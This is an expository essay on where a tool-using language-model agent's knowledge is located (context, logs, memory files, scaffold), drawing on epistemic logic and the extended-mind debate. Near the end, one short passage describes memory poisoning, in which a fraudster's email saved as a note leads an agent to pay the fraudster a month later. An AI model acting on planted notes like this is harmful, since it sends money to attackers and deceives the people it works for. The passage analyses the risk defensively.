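# Where the knowing agent ends in language-model systems with tools and memory

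## What it means to check that an agent knows something

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions by writing instructions, and ordinary software carries them out, for example by searching a folder, sending a message or paying a bill. People who deploy these agents write rules for them, some of which depend on what the agent knows, such as "do not report success if you know a test failed". It is usually clear whose knowledge such a rule refers to when it applies to a person, but less clear when it applies to an agent, because the relevant information can sit in several parts of the system and may never reach the model.

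An agent that pays a company's suppliers might have a rule that it must not pay an invoice if it knows that the supplier's account is closed. If it pays a supplier whose account is closed, whether it broke the rule seems to depend on where the closure notice was. The notice may have been in the model's training data, and so have left a trace in its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. It may have been in the context, the text that the model receives for its current step. Or it may have been in a file in the supplier's folder that the agent could have opened but didn't.

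If the notice was in the context, most people would say the agent knew. They would probably disagree with each other if it was in an unread file, because the agent could have retrieved it with one tool call, but nothing the model computed depended on it. The weights are even harder to judge, since a model can train on a text and be unable to reproduce any of it.

### One step of a scaffolded agent

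The scaffold, sometimes called the harness, is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and keeps its memory. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes the whole system as three parts: a language model that maps one string of text to another, a tool runner with its own state, and a runtime that passes text between them. The operations within each step run in a fixed order.

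The scaffold first builds the context by joining the developer's instructions, the user's request, the exchange so far and some stored material. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that stored material enters the context in coding agents. The scaffold loads certain rule files in full before work starts. It inserts only the names and descriptions of packaged instructions known as skills. An ordinary file enters the context only when the model calls a tool to read it.

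The model then uses the context and its weights to compute activations, which are internal numerical states, and uses these to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It generates its output one piece at a time. If the output contains a tool call, such as a request to pay invoice 114, the scaffold intercepts the call and runs the tool. The tool may read or change things that the model has never processed, such as a bank's database. The scaffold then appends all or part of the tool's result to the context. For example, it may include only the opening pages of a long file. The next step starts from the longer context, which excludes anything the scaffold cut off.

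Whether an agent follows a rule can depend on how the rule reaches it. Zhang and colleagues gave agents nine tasks, each of which depended on one rule in a rule file, and ran each task four times. The coding agent Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md and ignores one named AGENTS.md. For three of the nine rules, the agent complied in all four runs when the file was named CLAUDE.md and in none when the same text was in AGENTS.md. Four runs per task is a small sample, but the difference is large. The agent complied with another rule under either filename, and an agent in a different scaffold complied with it when no rule file was loaded. Complying with a rule is therefore weak evidence that an agent has read it.

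### Runs, local states and K φ

Computer scientists who study networks of communicating machines define knowledge in a way that applies to programs as well as to people. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with the agent's information. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of someone walking in San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of London. The walker knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but not whether it is sunny in London, because the walker's information is compatible with both sun and rain there.

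The formal version, as Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, sets it out, needs only a few terms. A run is one complete possible history of the system and its environment. The system R is the set of all runs that could occur. At time t in run r the agent has a local state, which consists of everything inside the chosen boundary at that moment. Two moments, whether in the same run or in different runs, are indistinguishable to the agent if its local state is the same at both. Then, writing K φ for "the agent knows φ":

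The agent knows φ at (r, t), written K φ, if and only if φ holds at every (r′, t′) in R where the agent has the same local state as at (r, t).

An example with two runs can be checked by hand. In the "closed" run, the account is closed and the supplier's folder contains the closure notice. In the "open" run, the account is open and the folder contains a renewal letter. In both runs, the agent has not opened the folder, and just before payment its context consists of the words "Pay invoice 114". Let φ be "the account is closed".

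| What counts as the local state | In the closed run | In the open run | K φ in the closed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | "Pay invoice 114" | "Pay invoice 114" | False |
| Context and folder | "Pay invoice 114", closure notice | "Pay invoice 114", renewal letter | True |

If the local state is the context alone, the closed run is indistinguishable from the open run, where φ is false, so K φ is false in the closed run. If the local state includes the folder, no other situation has the same local state as the closed run. φ is true in the closed run, so K φ is true there too. The machine and its payment are the same in both rows, but the payment breaks the rule only in the second.

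In the open run, K φ is false wherever the boundary is drawn. Every situation has the same local state as itself, so a fact that is false in the actual situation cannot hold in all the situations the definition covers. K is therefore factive, meaning that an agent can know only what is true. Fagin and colleagues call this the Knowledge Axiom and report that philosophers have taken it as the main difference between knowledge and belief. An agent that pays an open account despite a forged closure notice in its context may be reckless, but it has not broken a rule against paying accounts it knows are closed.

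A third run might have the closure notice in the folder even though the supplier has since reopened the account. If we add this run and the folder is inside the boundary, the agent has the same local state in the closed and reopened runs, so K φ becomes false in the closed run although nothing in that run has changed. Moses makes the same point with a message from Alice to Bob. Whether Alice knows that the message has arrived depends on whether the system contains runs in which messages get lost. This makes the definition hard to apply to an office, where notices can always be out of date. A checker who admits every conceivable history will find that the agent knows almost nothing, so someone has to decide which histories are too remote to count.

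The definition also relies on an outside observer to ascribe knowledge to the agent. Moses notes that it would allow us to say that a light switch in the "off" position knows the lamp is unlit. The agent need not compute what it knows or be able to report it, and it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Algorithmic knowledge is a stricter notion that includes only what the agent can produce by its own procedure when asked. Fagin and colleagues do not claim that any one notion is right for every purpose.

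Some rules require knowledge without mentioning it. Moses describes a bank whose cash machine may pay out only to customers in credit. Alice is in credit, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and has to refuse her because it can't distinguish her from a customer with no money. He proves more generally that if a fact is a necessary condition for an action, and the agent's local state fully determines whether it acts, then knowing the fact is also a necessary condition. So an agent that doesn't know the account is open can satisfy the rule "Pay only if the account is open" only by not paying. The invoice rule is less strict because it allows an agent to pay in ignorance. How much it allows depends on what counts as ignorance, and therefore on where the agent's boundary is drawn.

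### Where the boundary can go

The person who models the system chooses what counts as an agent's local state. Moses's rule of thumb is that it should consist of the information the agent may use when deciding what to do. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* takes it to hold all the information the agent has access to, and makes no assumption about its precise nature. For most programs these descriptions pick out the same information, but they arguably differ for a file the agent has not read. The agent has access to the file, in that it could call a tool to open it, but it cannot use the contents to choose its present action.

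A toy program shows how much depends on the choice. Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* considers the instruction "if you know that x = 0, add 1 to y". If x is in the agent's local state, the agent knows whether x is 0 and acts accordingly. If x is in the environment instead and can start at any value, the agent never knows that x is 0, and y never changes. If x is still in the environment but can only start at 0, the agent always knows that x is 0, and y increases at every step.

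For a language-model agent there are four main candidates: the weights, the context, the external store and the whole scaffold.

The weights do not change while an ordinary agent works. If the local state were the weights alone, it would be the same at every moment of every run of a given model, so the agent would know only facts that are true throughout the system. To credit the weights with knowledge of the closure notice, a checker has to include runs in which the account stayed open and the model was therefore trained without the notice. If the weights in those runs differ at all, the definition can count the closure as known, even if no prompt would ever elicit it from the model.

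The context changes from step to step and is the nearest thing to what the agent has in front of it. Its text should be considered separately from the activations that the model computes from it. With the weights fixed, and ignoring small numerical variations in the hardware, the same text produces the same activations, so the activations cannot differ between two situations in which the text is the same. But the text may contain the notice on page 90 of a long attachment while the activations that drive the next tool call carry hardly any trace of it. Counting all the activations together would hide this difference, because the earliest ones encode the text word by word and differ whenever the text does. Researchers instead examine the activations at a chosen point with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from them. Timing can also leave a fact in the text but not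 in the activations. If the model requests the supplier's file and the payment in the same output, the scaffold may add the notice to the context after the payment has gone through and before the model has computed anything from it.

The external store consists of the files, databases, logs and program variables that the scaffold can read but that are not in the context. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) counts an agent's memory, including its long-term memory, as internal to the agent, and distinguishes actions on that memory from actions on the outside environment. This does not settle which stores count as memory. For example, one can accept an agent's own notes as part of the agent but exclude a folder that the accounts department filled.

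The whole scaffold includes all of this, plus the tools' own state and the code that connects the parts. Suppose the payment tool looks up the account, receives the status "closed", and pays anyway because of a programming error. Under this boundary, the agent knew the account was closed, even though the status never entered the context or any file. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the field into weights, context and harness, calls the line between agent and environment "a design choice with real performance consequences". Under the invoice rule, where that line is drawn also determines who is at fault.

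If the set of runs stays fixed, adding material to the local state never takes knowledge away, because it can only separate situations that were indistinguishable before. A wider boundary therefore makes the invoice rule stricter, since there are more occasions on which the agent knows of a closure and must not pay. But it makes a rule such as "pay only if you know that the account is open" easier to satisfy, so no single boundary is the cautious choice for both rules.

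### Why the order of tool calls is not enough

Much current work on checking agents uses temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold before, after or at every point in a sequence of events, and avoids the word "know". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language in this area. Its examples include rules that an agent must not access data while unauthenticated and that an output check must immediately follow each tool call. *AgentLTL* (2026) similarly treats each tool call as a typed event and tests the sequence against a formula. A program can check such rules from a log, which is a considerable advantage.

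The invoice rule does not fit this form. Two logs can show the same three calls, with the same arguments and in the same order: list the invoices, read the supplier's file, pay invoice 114. Suppose the file contained the closure notice in one case, and the scaffold placed it in the context, while in the other case the file contained a renewal letter. Only the agent that had received the notice broke the rule.

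It helps to record the results of tool calls as well as the calls themselves. *MENTOR* (2026) lets a condition depend on a call's arguments and its outcome, and it turns natural-language requests into pseudo tool calls that a rule can mention. A checker could then forbid any payment on an account after a tool has returned a closure notice for it. If notices are reliable and always arrive through tools, this rule is a good substitute for the rule about knowledge. But it would wrongly flag an agent whose scaffold had cut off the notice before it reached the context, and it could miss a notice that the developer had put in the standing instructions.

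Even with a fuller log, K φ still depends on runs other than the one that took place. Halpern points out that one cannot in general tell from a single run whether an agent has followed a program that contains tests for knowledge. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, go further and construct two hiring systems with exactly the same set of possible histories. In each round, a recruiter fixes a preferred job and gender, an applicant applies with a job and gender, and an offer follows if they match. The applicant can observe the recruiter's preference after the decision in one system but not in the other. After a rejection, the applicant in the first system knows what would have won the offer, while the applicant in the second knows only that something should have been different. This difference in knowledge comes entirely from what each applicant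 can observe.

To check the invoice rule, someone must choose a boundary and a set of alternative histories, and know what was inside the boundary when the agent paid. Often there is no record of what was inside. Zhang and colleagues report that current memory systems copy selected files into the prompt without recording what they supplied, and the file at a given path may have changed since. Some tools do save the messages and tool outputs at a given step, which establishes much of what was in the context. If the boundary includes the supplier's folder, someone must also have kept a copy of the folder from the moment the agent paid.

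## A two-process program from 1986 and four answers to what one process knows

Computer scientists had to decide what counts as a program's local state long before language-model agents existed, and some of their programs are small enough to work through by hand. In 1986, Katz and Taubenfeld asked in *What Processes Know* what one process can know about the rest of a concurrent program, in which several processes run at the same time. They found several reasonable definitions of this knowledge, which differ in how much information about the process they take into account.

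They imagine that someone stops the program partway through and wants to establish whether a statement about its overall state is true. This person has the complete text of the program and a description of its permitted inputs, and may also have some local information about one process. If the statement follows from all of this, the process knows it. Four amounts of local information give four kinds of knowledge:

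- Invariant knowledge uses no local information.
- Location knowledge uses the process's position in its own code, meaning the last command it carried out.
- State knowledge uses that position and the current values of the variables the process can see.
- History knowledge uses every event in which the process has taken part, in order.

### Working out the four answers

The main example is a 1986 program in which two processes send each other one message. Process 1 sets a variable x to 1 or 2, sends x to process 2, and stores the reply in x, overwriting the number it sent. Process 2 sets its own variable y to 1, 2 or 3, receives the number from process 1, and replies with the sum of that number and y. The program does not determine which values the processes pick, and process 1 never receives y itself.

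Suppose process 1 sent 1 and received 3. What does it now know about y? There are six ways the exchange can go.

| Number process 1 sends | y | Sum process 1 receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |

Without local information, process 1 cannot rule out any stage of the program, including the very start, before process 2 has set y. It knows from the program text only that y is 1, 2, 3 or undefined, and this is its invariant knowledge.

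Location knowledge adds that process 1 has carried out its last command, which was to receive the reply. Process 2 sets y before it replies, so process 1 knows that y has been set to 1, 2 or 3. All six rows of the table are still possible.

With state knowledge, process 1 also knows that x is 3. Only two rows have a sum of 3, one where process 1 sent 1 and y is 2, and one where it sent 2 and y is 1. So process 1 knows that y is 1 or 2, but it can't tell which because the reply has overwritten the number it sent.

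Under history knowledge, process 1 knows about the first event, in which it set x to 1. Only one row has a first number of 1 and a sum of 3, so process 1 knows that y is 2.

State knowledge would have been enough if the reply had been 2 or 5, because each of those sums appears in only one row. Overwriting the first number matters only when the reply is 3 or 4.

Most programs have too many runs to list in a table, so Katz and Taubenfeld also give a proof method. They start from a standard verification technique, which attaches to each command an assertion that is true whenever the process has just carried out that command. They show that if these assertions stay true whatever the other processes do, each one is location knowledge. In the example, they prove that after process 1's last command, x equals y plus the number process 2 received, that this number is 1 or 2, and that y is 1, 2 or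 3. Adding x = 3 leaves only 1 and 2 for y. For history knowledge, they include the first number in the assertions for process 1 and carry it across the message into the assertions for process 2, which gives y = 2. They acknowledge that this last method misses some of what a history can imply. A language model doesn't come with such assertions, so someone checking an agent will probably have to compare a small number of realistic alternatives instead.

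Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, treat choices like these as settings of a single parameter. They give each process a "view" at every moment, which can be anything its history determines and which takes the place of the local state in K φ. At one extreme, the view never changes, and the process has only invariant knowledge, which is knowledge of what is true at every moment of every run. At the other extreme, the view is the complete history, which distinguishes more situations than any other view. If the view is the current local state, a process can forget, as process 1 does when the reply is 3, because different histories may lead to the same state.

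### The same program as an agent with a log

The example carries over to a purchasing agent. Suppose the agent orders goods for £100 or £200, and the supplier's system adds a delivery charge of £100, £200 or £300 and returns only the total. The agent orders goods for £100, and the system returns a total of £300. To save space, the scaffold then removes the order from the context but leaves the total. The scaffold's log still contains the order.

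If the local state is the context alone, the agent knows only that delivery cost £100 or £200, but if the local state also includes the log, the agent knows that it cost £200. Each of the four kinds of knowledge roughly corresponds to a boundary one can draw around such an agent.

| Kind of knowledge | What process 1 knows about y | Nearest boundary for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1, 2, 3 or undefined | The weights alone, which are the same at every step |
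| Location | 1, 2 or 3 | The stage the scaffold has reached in its routine |
| State | 1 or 2 | The context |
| History | 2 | The context and a complete log |

The analogy is loosest between the last two rows. Katz and Taubenfeld define state knowledge by a process's "visible state", which is the local state if processes communicate only by messages, and includes every variable the process can test if they share memory. An agent with a tool for reading its log is more like a process with shared memory, so one could argue that the log is part of its visible state and that the agent has state knowledge of the delivery charge. An agent without such a tool is more like process 1, which has no command that recovers the first number. The same log can therefore count as state or as history, depending on which tools the scaffold provides.

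A real log also differs from a process's history, which contains all the events in which the process took part and no others. The log may omit some of the agent's steps, and it may include events in which the model had no part, such as a price lookup inside a tool. Katz and Taubenfeld repeat an earlier warning that a process can't reasonably be expected to record its whole history, since this would take unlimited storage. They note that partial histories give many intermediate levels of knowledge. Most agent logs presumably fall among these levels.

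The four answers also assume that whoever assesses process 1's knowledge has the program text. We can infer something about y from the reply of 3 only because we know that process 2 adds y to the number it receives. If we knew nothing about process 2, we could infer nothing about y even from a complete history of process 1. Similarly, the purchasing agent's log determines the delivery charge only if the total is always the price of the goods plus delivery. If the supplier sometimes adds tax, other runs can have the same order and total but a different delivery charge, so widening the boundary to include the log does not give the agent knowledge of the charge.

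### Stored sentences and information in a state

When process 1 finishes, its one variable contains the number 3. The process contains no statement about y, so it may seem odd to say that it knows anything about y. AI researchers in the 1980s disagreed about whether a machine needs such statements to know something.

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, called the prevailing view the "interpreted-symbolic-structure approach". On this view, a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence in a formal language that expresses the fact, or other sentences from which such a sentence follows by logical rules. He contrasted this with the "situated-automata approach", which explains knowledge by the relation between the states of a machine and its environment over time. The person analysing the machine uses logic to describe this relation, but the machine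 need not contain any logic.

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi drew the same contrast in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986). They associated the older approach with particular data structures, such as networks of linked concepts and databases of logical formulas. For the newer approach, they gave the definition that K φ expresses.

A machine built on the situated-automata approach can be very simple. A 1994 overview, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, repeats an example from Leslie Kaelbling. A designer tells a compiler that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. The compiler does the reasoning in advance and produces a small circuit. The circuit contains no sentence about rain and makes no inferences, but when the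 output bit is on, the ground is wet in every situation that fits the designer's description. By the definition of K φ, a machine whose local state is just that bit knows that the ground is wet when the bit is on.

A single value can also carry a large amount of information. In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990), one memory location contains a lower bound on the age of a person called Fred. If the bound is 20 and everyone over 18 can vote, that location carries the information that Fred can vote, that he is at least 19, that he is at least 18, and so on. There is no limit to how many sentences follow from the number, and the machine needs no space to store any of them. *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) treats the components of a digital machine as separate agents, down to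 individual logic gates, so the question of which part of a machine to treat as the knower arises even for a circuit.

The two approaches can disagree about what an agent knows. Suppose an agent that pays invoices has a forged notice in its context saying that a supplier's account is closed. On the view Rosenschein describes, the agent would count as knowing that the account is closed, because the notice is a stored sentence. If we require information instead, the agent does not know this, because the account is not closed.

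The purchasing agent shows a difference in the other direction, because its context and log together determine the delivery charge, but neither contains a sentence that gives it. Someone who also accepts sentences that follow from stored ones might still say that the agent knows the charge, but would need a stored sentence saying that the total is the price of the goods plus delivery. The situated-automata approach requires only that this relation hold in every run.

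Because a language model's context is text, one can check a rule by searching the context for the relevant sentence. This test is easy to run and often sensible, but it relies on the stored-sentence approach and can miss a fact that follows from two figures in different parts of the context.

### Why the information-based notion is external

Fagin and colleagues call knowledge defined by a machine's state "external". They mean that a designer uses it to reason about the system, and that the process itself cannot use it to answer questions. Katz and Taubenfeld similarly ask what it means for "(an observer of) a process" to know something.

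Halpern and Moses give an example of how designers use the notion. A program that sends data over an unreliable network keeps a copy of each packet until it receives an acknowledgement, then deletes the copy. Designers explain this by saying that once the sender has the acknowledgement, it knows the packet arrived. The program only tests for the acknowledgement and deletes the copy. The word "knows" describes the feature of the design that makes the deletion safe: in every run where the sender has received the acknowledgement, the packet has arrived.

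Process 1 is even less able to use what it knows. It stops after receiving the 3, and it has no command that subtracts the first number or reports y. It has history knowledge of y = 2 in the sense that an observer with the program text and the history could prove that y is 2. If process 1 had an instruction to print y whenever it knew y, the external definition would specify when it should print but not how it could work out what to print.

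An external notion of knowledge also avoids some familiar objections. An agent that satisfies the usual axioms for knowledge knows every consequence of what it knows, and whenever it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. Philosophers have doubted that people are like this. Fagin and colleagues reply that the axioms are uncontroversial for the external notion. If the ground is wet in every situation compatible with a circuit's state, then any consequence of wet ground also holds in all those situations, however simple the circuit is.

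Unlike these processes, a language-model agent can be asked a question. But its reply is a further output of the model, and it can disagree with K φ. The agent might say it doesn't know what delivery cost when the charge follows from two lines in its context, or it might state a charge it has no way to know. Testing what an agent can answer is closer to testing its algorithmic knowledge. Halpern and Moses say that if we want a process's knowledge to correspond closely to the actions it can perform, we often have to take its computational power into account. This seems particularly important for rules that require an agent to act, because the agent has to act on what it can work out at the time, while an auditor can spend a week working out what follows from a log.

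### Widening the boundary over the same runs

The four answers about y become more precise as local information grows. The possibilities go from 1, 2, 3 or undefined, to 1, 2 or 3, to 1 or 2, and finally to 2. Process 1 never loses knowledge of a fact about y. This is true in general, and the proof is short.

Suppose a wide boundary includes everything inside a narrow one. Let φ be a fact that does not mention knowledge, and let R be the set of runs, which is the same for both boundaries.

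1. Suppose the agent knows φ at (r, t) under the narrow boundary. Then φ is true at every (r′, t′) in R where the narrow local state is the same as at (r, t).
2. Take any (r′, t′) in R where the wide local state is the same as at (r, t). The wide local state includes the narrow one, so the narrow local state is the same there too.
3. By step 1, φ is true at (r′, t′).
4. Since (r′, t′) could be any situation with the same wide local state, the agent knows φ at (r, t) under the wide boundary.

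The result compares two descriptions of one machine, so it doesn't imply that giving a model more text will always leave it better informed. If a developer changes the scaffold to add the log to the context, the model may choose different actions. That would change the set of runs, and the proof would no longer apply.

The wide boundary also has to include everything in the narrow one. The context and the log together include everything in the context, but the log alone may not. If the scaffold records tool calls but not the developer's instructions, an agent can know something from its context that it doesn't know from its log.

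The proof requires φ not to mention knowledge because the truth of a statement such as "the agent does not know the charge" can depend on where the boundary is. For example, with state knowledge, process 1 doesn't know that y is 2, and it knows that it doesn't, since its state is the same in both of the remaining cases. With history knowledge, it does know that y is 2, so the sentence "process 1 doesn't know that y is 2" is now false and process 1 can't know it. If "know" inside that sentence still refers to state knowledge, the sentence stays true and the proof still works.

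Versions of this result appear in the early literature. Halpern and Moses observe that the complete history gives a process at least as much knowledge as any other view, provided the facts in question do not involve knowledge. Rosenschein and Kaelbling prove a property that they call spatial monotonicity. They take the information in a memory location to be the set of situations in which the location has its current value, so a smaller set means more information. If location a has value u and location b has value v, then for the two locations together

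M[a, b](u, v) = M[a](u) ∩ M[b](v),

where M gives the set of situations and ∩ leaves only those that belong to both sets. This intersection can't be larger than either set, so the pair carries all the information that each location carries separately. Fagin and colleagues include a corresponding axiom for groups. It states that whatever one process knows also follows from the local states of all the processes taken together, which is distributed knowledge.

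### Opposite effects on permissions and duties

These works analyse programs, not rules of conduct, so applying the result to rules is an inference. Suppose the purchasing agent has two rules about the same fact:

- Claim a refund only if you know that delivery cost more than the goods.
- If you know that delivery cost more than the goods, report it to the purchasing manager.

The goods cost £100 and delivery cost £200, so the fact is true. As before, the context contains only the total of £300, and the log contains the order. The agent claims a refund and reports nothing.

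| Boundary | Does the agent know that delivery cost more? | Rule on refunds | Rule on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | No | Broken | Followed |
| Context and log | Yes | Followed | Broken |

The same pattern holds for any fact φ that does not mention knowledge. A wider boundary can only add to the facts of this kind that an agent knows. It can therefore remove breaches of a rule of the form "act only if you know φ", which an agent breaks by acting without knowing φ, but it can't create new ones. An agent breaks a rule of the form "if you know φ, you must act" by knowing φ and failing to act, so a wider boundary can create breaches of this rule but can't remove any. The invoice rule behaves like a duty because knowledge triggers it too.

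For this reason, a checker can sometimes reach a verdict without settling where the boundary is. If an agent acts without the knowledge a permission requires under the widest plausible boundary, it also breaks the rule under every narrower one. For example, if the goods had cost £200 and delivery £100, the agent could not have known under any boundary that delivery cost more, so its refund claim would break the rule. Halpern and Moses reason similarly when they choose the complete history for proofs of impossibility, because a process that cannot perform an action even with the knowledge its complete history provides generally cannot perform it at all.

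The reverse holds for a duty. If an agent has the relevant knowledge under the narrowest plausible boundary and fails to act, it has broken the rule under every wider one. Suppose the scaffold had left the order in the context beside the total, and the total is always goods plus delivery. Under both boundaries in the table, the agent would then have known that delivery cost more, and its silence would have broken the rule.

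The widest boundary for a language-model agent is not obvious. Halpern and Moses require a process's view to depend only on its history, so the widest view they consider is the complete history. That history does not include a file the agent has never opened. A boundary around the whole scaffold does include such files, so it may give the agent more knowledge than its complete history does. A permission that looks broken when judged by the history might then count as followed.

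A wide boundary can also make a duty difficult or impossible to follow. Suppose the purchasing agent has no tool for reading the log, so it must decide whether to report from its context alone. When the total is £300, its context is the same whether the goods cost £100 or £200. If it reports every such total, it never breaks the duty, but it sends a false report whenever the goods cost £200. If it stays silent, it breaks the duty whenever the goods cost £100, provided the boundary includes the log. If the manager also forbids false reports, no policy based on the context alone, even a random one, will satisfy both rules in every run. The developer would have to leave the order in the context, give the agent a way to read the log, or stop counting the log when applying the duty.

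Widening the boundary has the opposite effect on some common instructions that depend on what an agent does not know, such as "if you do not know the delivery charge, ask the supplier". Judged by its context alone, the purchasing agent doesn't know the charge and breaks the rule by not asking. If the log is inside the boundary, the agent knows the charge and has no duty to ask, even if the model could not read the log.

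## Otto's notebook and whether a memory file can hold an agent's beliefs

The definition of K φ works with any boundary and gives no reason to prefer one. Philosophers of mind have looked for a reason by thinking about people who rely on written records. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that some of a person's beliefs can be outside the body, and researchers have since asked whether the same is true of AI systems that keep external records.

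### Otto and Inga

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street.

Clark and Chalmers say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. A person is thinking about very few of their beliefs at any moment, and philosophers call the rest standing beliefs. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also had a standing belief about the museum before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

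Clark and Chalmers rely on what philosophers now call the parity principle. According to this principle, if part of the world works in a way that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, then it is part of the cognitive process. They first apply it to Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so turning the shape on the screen is part of their thinking.

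Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They argue that we would then have to add the notebook to the explanation of almost everything Otto does, which would be as pointless as explaining Inga's actions by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook explains why he and Otto go to different places.

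The Twin Otto comparison is easy to run in software. A tester can take two copies of an agent that pays invoices, with the same weights and instructions. The tester writes in one copy's memory file that a supplier's account is closed, and in the other's that it is open. If only the first copy refuses to pay, over enough repetitions to rule out chance, the notes are guiding payments much as the notebook guides Otto. If both copies pay, neither note is working as a belief about whether to pay.

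### A memory file and a web page

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when its information would be relevant.
- The information is directly available without difficulty.
- Otto automatically endorses the information when he retrieves it.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

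Clark and Chalmers consider it debatable whether a person must have endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief. They also say that the word "belief" applies less clearly as the features of Otto's case disappear, and that in some cases there may be no definite answer about whether something is a belief.

Suppose the invoice agent adds notes to a memory file as it works. Before every step, the scaffold searches the file for the notes that best match the current task and copies them into the context. Last month, the agent read a closure notice and wrote in the file that the supplier's account was closed. A second agent has no such note, but today it fetches a web page that lists the account as closed.

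| Condition | Memory file searched before every step | Web page fetched once |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly available and used | Met | Not met |
| Directly accessible | Met for notes that the search reliably finds | Met only while the page is in the context |
| Automatically endorsed | Depends on how the model treats notes | Depends on the model, and risky if it happens |
| Endorsed when written | Met if the agent wrote the note because it accepted it | Not met |

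The first condition requires an agent to use the resource as well as have it available. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave agents a fast memory store for a six-turn task about a trip. The agents saved up to 17 items but read the store only once per run, with a search that returned at most eight. Khan and Lipizzi do not claim that this store was part of the agents' working memory, but they do make that claim for a design in which the scaffold checks the store before every action to see whether the agent has already done the same thing. The scaffold's code acts on the result, so the store is used whether or not the model chooses to check it.

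Khan and Lipizzi also treat availability as a matter of speed. They gave the checking code a fixed time budget per turn and varied only how quickly the store responded. When the store ran inside the agent's process, the agents repeated none of 12 actions. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, no lookup fitted into the budget, so the scaffold stopped consulting the store and the agents repeated 7.2 actions on average. A scaffold without a time budget could wait and supply the same note, so speed alone probably matters little to whether the invoice agent believes that an account is closed.

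The scaffold can guarantee that a note reaches the context, but not that the model will rely on it. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) similarly argues that a language model and its indexed files form an extended cognitive system only if the model consults the files, rather than bypassing them because it "already knows" the answer. Running twin agents with different notes is one way to test whether the model relies on them.

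Past endorsement is harder to apply, because it is unclear whether a language model consciously endorses anything. A weaker version would require only that the agent wrote the note because it had accepted that the account was closed. This would still exclude a file that the scaffold fills by automatically copying in every tool result.

The web page resembles a guidebook that Otto consults once. Clark and Chalmers say we would be much less likely to ascribe a standing belief to him in that case, and they expect the internet as a whole to fail several of the conditions for most people. Once the second agent has fetched the page, the text is in its context, and the agent may believe the text for the rest of the task. But it did not believe the text before fetching the page, even though the page was only one tool call away.

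A folder that the accounts department fills is an intermediate case. A closure notice in it is a reasonable candidate for a belief if the agent opens the folder before every payment and relies on what it finds, but a poor candidate if the agent usually pays without looking. The conditions therefore support a boundary that includes more than the context but less than everything the scaffold can read.

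An agent that habitually neglects the folder therefore has fewer beliefs about closed accounts. This is awkward because a rule that depends on those beliefs then restricts the agent less. A developer who wants the agent to check the folder needs a separate rule requiring it to do so.

### Endorsing what anyone can write

Otto has some reason to trust his notebook because he wrote the entries, but an agent's memory file may contain text from emails, shared documents and web pages. If the agent automatically endorses every note, anyone who can get text into the file can give the agent false beliefs. A fraudster could send an email saying that a supplier's bank details have changed. If the scaffold saves this as a note, the agent may pay the fraudster a month later, when nothing in the context shows where the note came from.

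Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had inserted into his notebook, but they give no definite answer. The planted entry can meet all their conditions for belief except that Otto endorsed it in the past. That condition, which they are least sure about, is therefore the only one that depends on how an entry got there.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises a similar problem for people who use language models. It argues that users should not automatically endorse a model's output, and describes automatic endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI systems fail. It concludes that a person who uses a language model well has "consulted" it rather than extended their mind with it.

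An agent that checks where a note came from before relying on it is safer than one that accepts every note. But if an agent must endorse notes automatically for them to count as its beliefs, the more careful agent's memory file is a worse candidate for holding its beliefs. It would be strange if taking more care with its records meant they no longer contained its beliefs, which suggests that this condition is too strict.

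### Whether the notebook is like memory

Human memory does not meet the condition either. Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, draws on psychological research to argue that human memory meets only the requirement of constant access. People store relevant information that they never believed, and much of what they have stored is inaccessible at any given moment. When they retrieve something, they assess it, for example by judging where it probably came from, and often reject it. If Inga's memory fails most of the conditions, it is hard to see why Otto's notebook should have to meet them.

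Michaelian considers a weaker set of conditions. The person still needs constant access to the resource, but only some of its information has to be available. The person decides whether to endorse what they retrieve, although they must trust some of it, and they store information because it is relevant. An agent that checks its notes can meet these conditions. The web page still does not meet them, because the agent does not have constant access to it as it does to its memory file.

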